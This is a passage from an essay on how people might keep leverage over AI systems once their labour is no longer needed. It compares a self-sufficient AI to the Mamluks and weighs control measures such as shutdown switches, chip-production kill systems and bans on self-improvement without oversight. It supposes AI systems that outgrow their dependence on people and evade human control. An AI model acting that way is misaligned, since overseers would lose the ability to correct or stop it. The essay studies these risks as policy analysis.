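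The mamluks went on to rule for 267 years. By the late thirteenth century they alone decided whom to buy and train as new mamluks, so nobody else could use recruitment to control them. An AI that ran its own training and chip production would be in a similar position. But the mamluks still needed farmers to feed them and merchants to bring them recruits. According to the essay, Cairo under their rule was one of the largest and richest cities of its time. A self-sufficient AI would not depend on people the way the mamluks depended on the Egyptians they ruled.

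The mamluks also needed people to accept their rule, but they gave up very little to get that acceptance. After killing Turanshah they made al-Salih's widow head of state, and when supporters of the old dynasty rebelled, they named a ten-year-old prince of that family as sultan. Later they kept caliphs who reigned in name only.

### Withholding permission

An AI company needs permission to sell its models, connect to the grid and build on land, and people can withhold that permission even when their work is worth nothing to the company. An AI acting on its own would need permission too, because no court will currently enforce its contracts or protect its property. Salib and Goldstein expect judges and police to apply the law even if they doubt its wisdom, so a change in the law can alter what thousands of officials do.

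On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department withheld permission by using export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice, although an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

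The Commerce Department got its way through government force rather than by holding back help, since Anthropic would have gone on selling its models without the department. Because the government had legitimacy, officials only had to issue an order and did not have to seize a data centre. The episode shows that a state can still stop a leading AI company within days, but not that the public can. People can hardly give or withhold consent to rules they cannot see, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing AI.

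Local resistance to data centres comes closer to leverage. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale (November 2026), reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on electricity bills that people blamed on data centres. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026) says that AI seemed to have decided votes only in some local races and ballot measures. Even so, Reuters reported that month that investors worried the Democrats' victory would slow data-centre construction.

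AI companies need land and electricity that they can't simply take, so a farmer who refuses to sell them a field has leverage. A council that forbids the sale is using force, because the courts will stop the farmer if he tries to sell. Either way, one refusal achieves little if the next county lets the company build there. Residents would have more influence if many places set the same conditions, but each place would then be tempted to relax its conditions to get the tax revenue.

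The third event came on 8 October, when Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He had no means of compelling workers to leave, but asked them to use their companies' need for them as leverage. Leading researchers are hard to replace, so a company that lost many of them at once would have a strong reason to make concessions.

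But an appeal doesn't withdraw anyone's labor, and even a walkout might not work well. The people most likely to leave are those who worry most about safety, and a company can continue without them if their colleagues stay. Those who remain may then be less willing to object. If Lifland and colleagues are right about how soon AI will surpass the best human researchers, staff could also lose this leverage in 2027.

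Departures may have more effect on public opinion. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* reports that public attention to the danger surged when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning that AI could cause human extinction. Voters who listen to such warnings can press for action from governments, which have force that employees lack.

People's permission can therefore still matter after their labour is no longer needed, but only while someone is willing and able to enforce a refusal. A company obeys an order to withdraw a model because it expects officials to act if it doesn't. If AI systems did the officials' work, enforcement would be only as reliable as those systems.

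### Keeping people necessary on purpose

If people's leverage depends on AI's need for them, people could try to preserve that need. Salib and Goldstein suggest forbidding AI systems to improve at tasks that the systems value but people still do better. They would also ban AI systems from making themselves more capable without human oversight, and might require them to report how they use their computing power. An AI that owned property would have something to lose from fines, but the fines would have to be severe because it might break these rules long before it harmed anyone.

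Their other two proposals rely on fear, and would work just as well if people's labour were worthless. One is a switch that could shut down a dangerous AI, which they argue would discourage an attack even if it worked only some of the time. The other is a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. This would hurt an AI badly but people only moderately, since most ordinary computing does not need such chips.

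Smith wants laws to stop AI from using too much energy and land, though perhaps not the hard cap on data centres that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed. Such limits would protect the energy and land that people need to live. They would also keep AI scarce, which would leave more jobs where it makes sense to hire a person.

Salib and Goldstein admit that these rules would deprive people of benefits AI could have provided in the areas where it was held back. A hospital that had to keep human surgeons after machines became safer would lose patients it could have saved.

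Competition makes the cost harder to bear. Suppose two data-centre companies start at the same size. One keeps its human technicians and grows by 5% a year, while the other replaces them and grows by 10%. After 20 years the second is about two and a half times as large, so it can buy more chips, hire more lobbyists and offer lower prices. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to face the same pressure. Yudkowsky similarly argues that if OpenAI built an AI that was content with little, the company would go on to build a more profitable one, and that if OpenAI stopped there, Meta or some other company would keep going.

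A rule that bound every company would remove this disadvantage within a country, just as a ban on child labour protects employers who would rather not hire children. Removing it between countries would take a treaty. Yudkowsky wants a treaty that shuts down the development of superintelligent AI everywhere. A treaty that only kept people in certain jobs would require governments to give up less, but it would be harder to check, because inspectors can find a large data centre more easily than they can tell whether its technicians are really necessary.

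A government strong enough to enforce such a rule could also protect people directly, for example by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. People would then be safe because of the government's power, not because anyone needed them. But keeping people in essential jobs would be harder to reverse than a promise of income. A new government could cancel the payments in a day. If no machine could yet maintain the power grid, a government or an AI that wanted to do without people would first have to build and test robots to do it, and people could still strike in the meantime.
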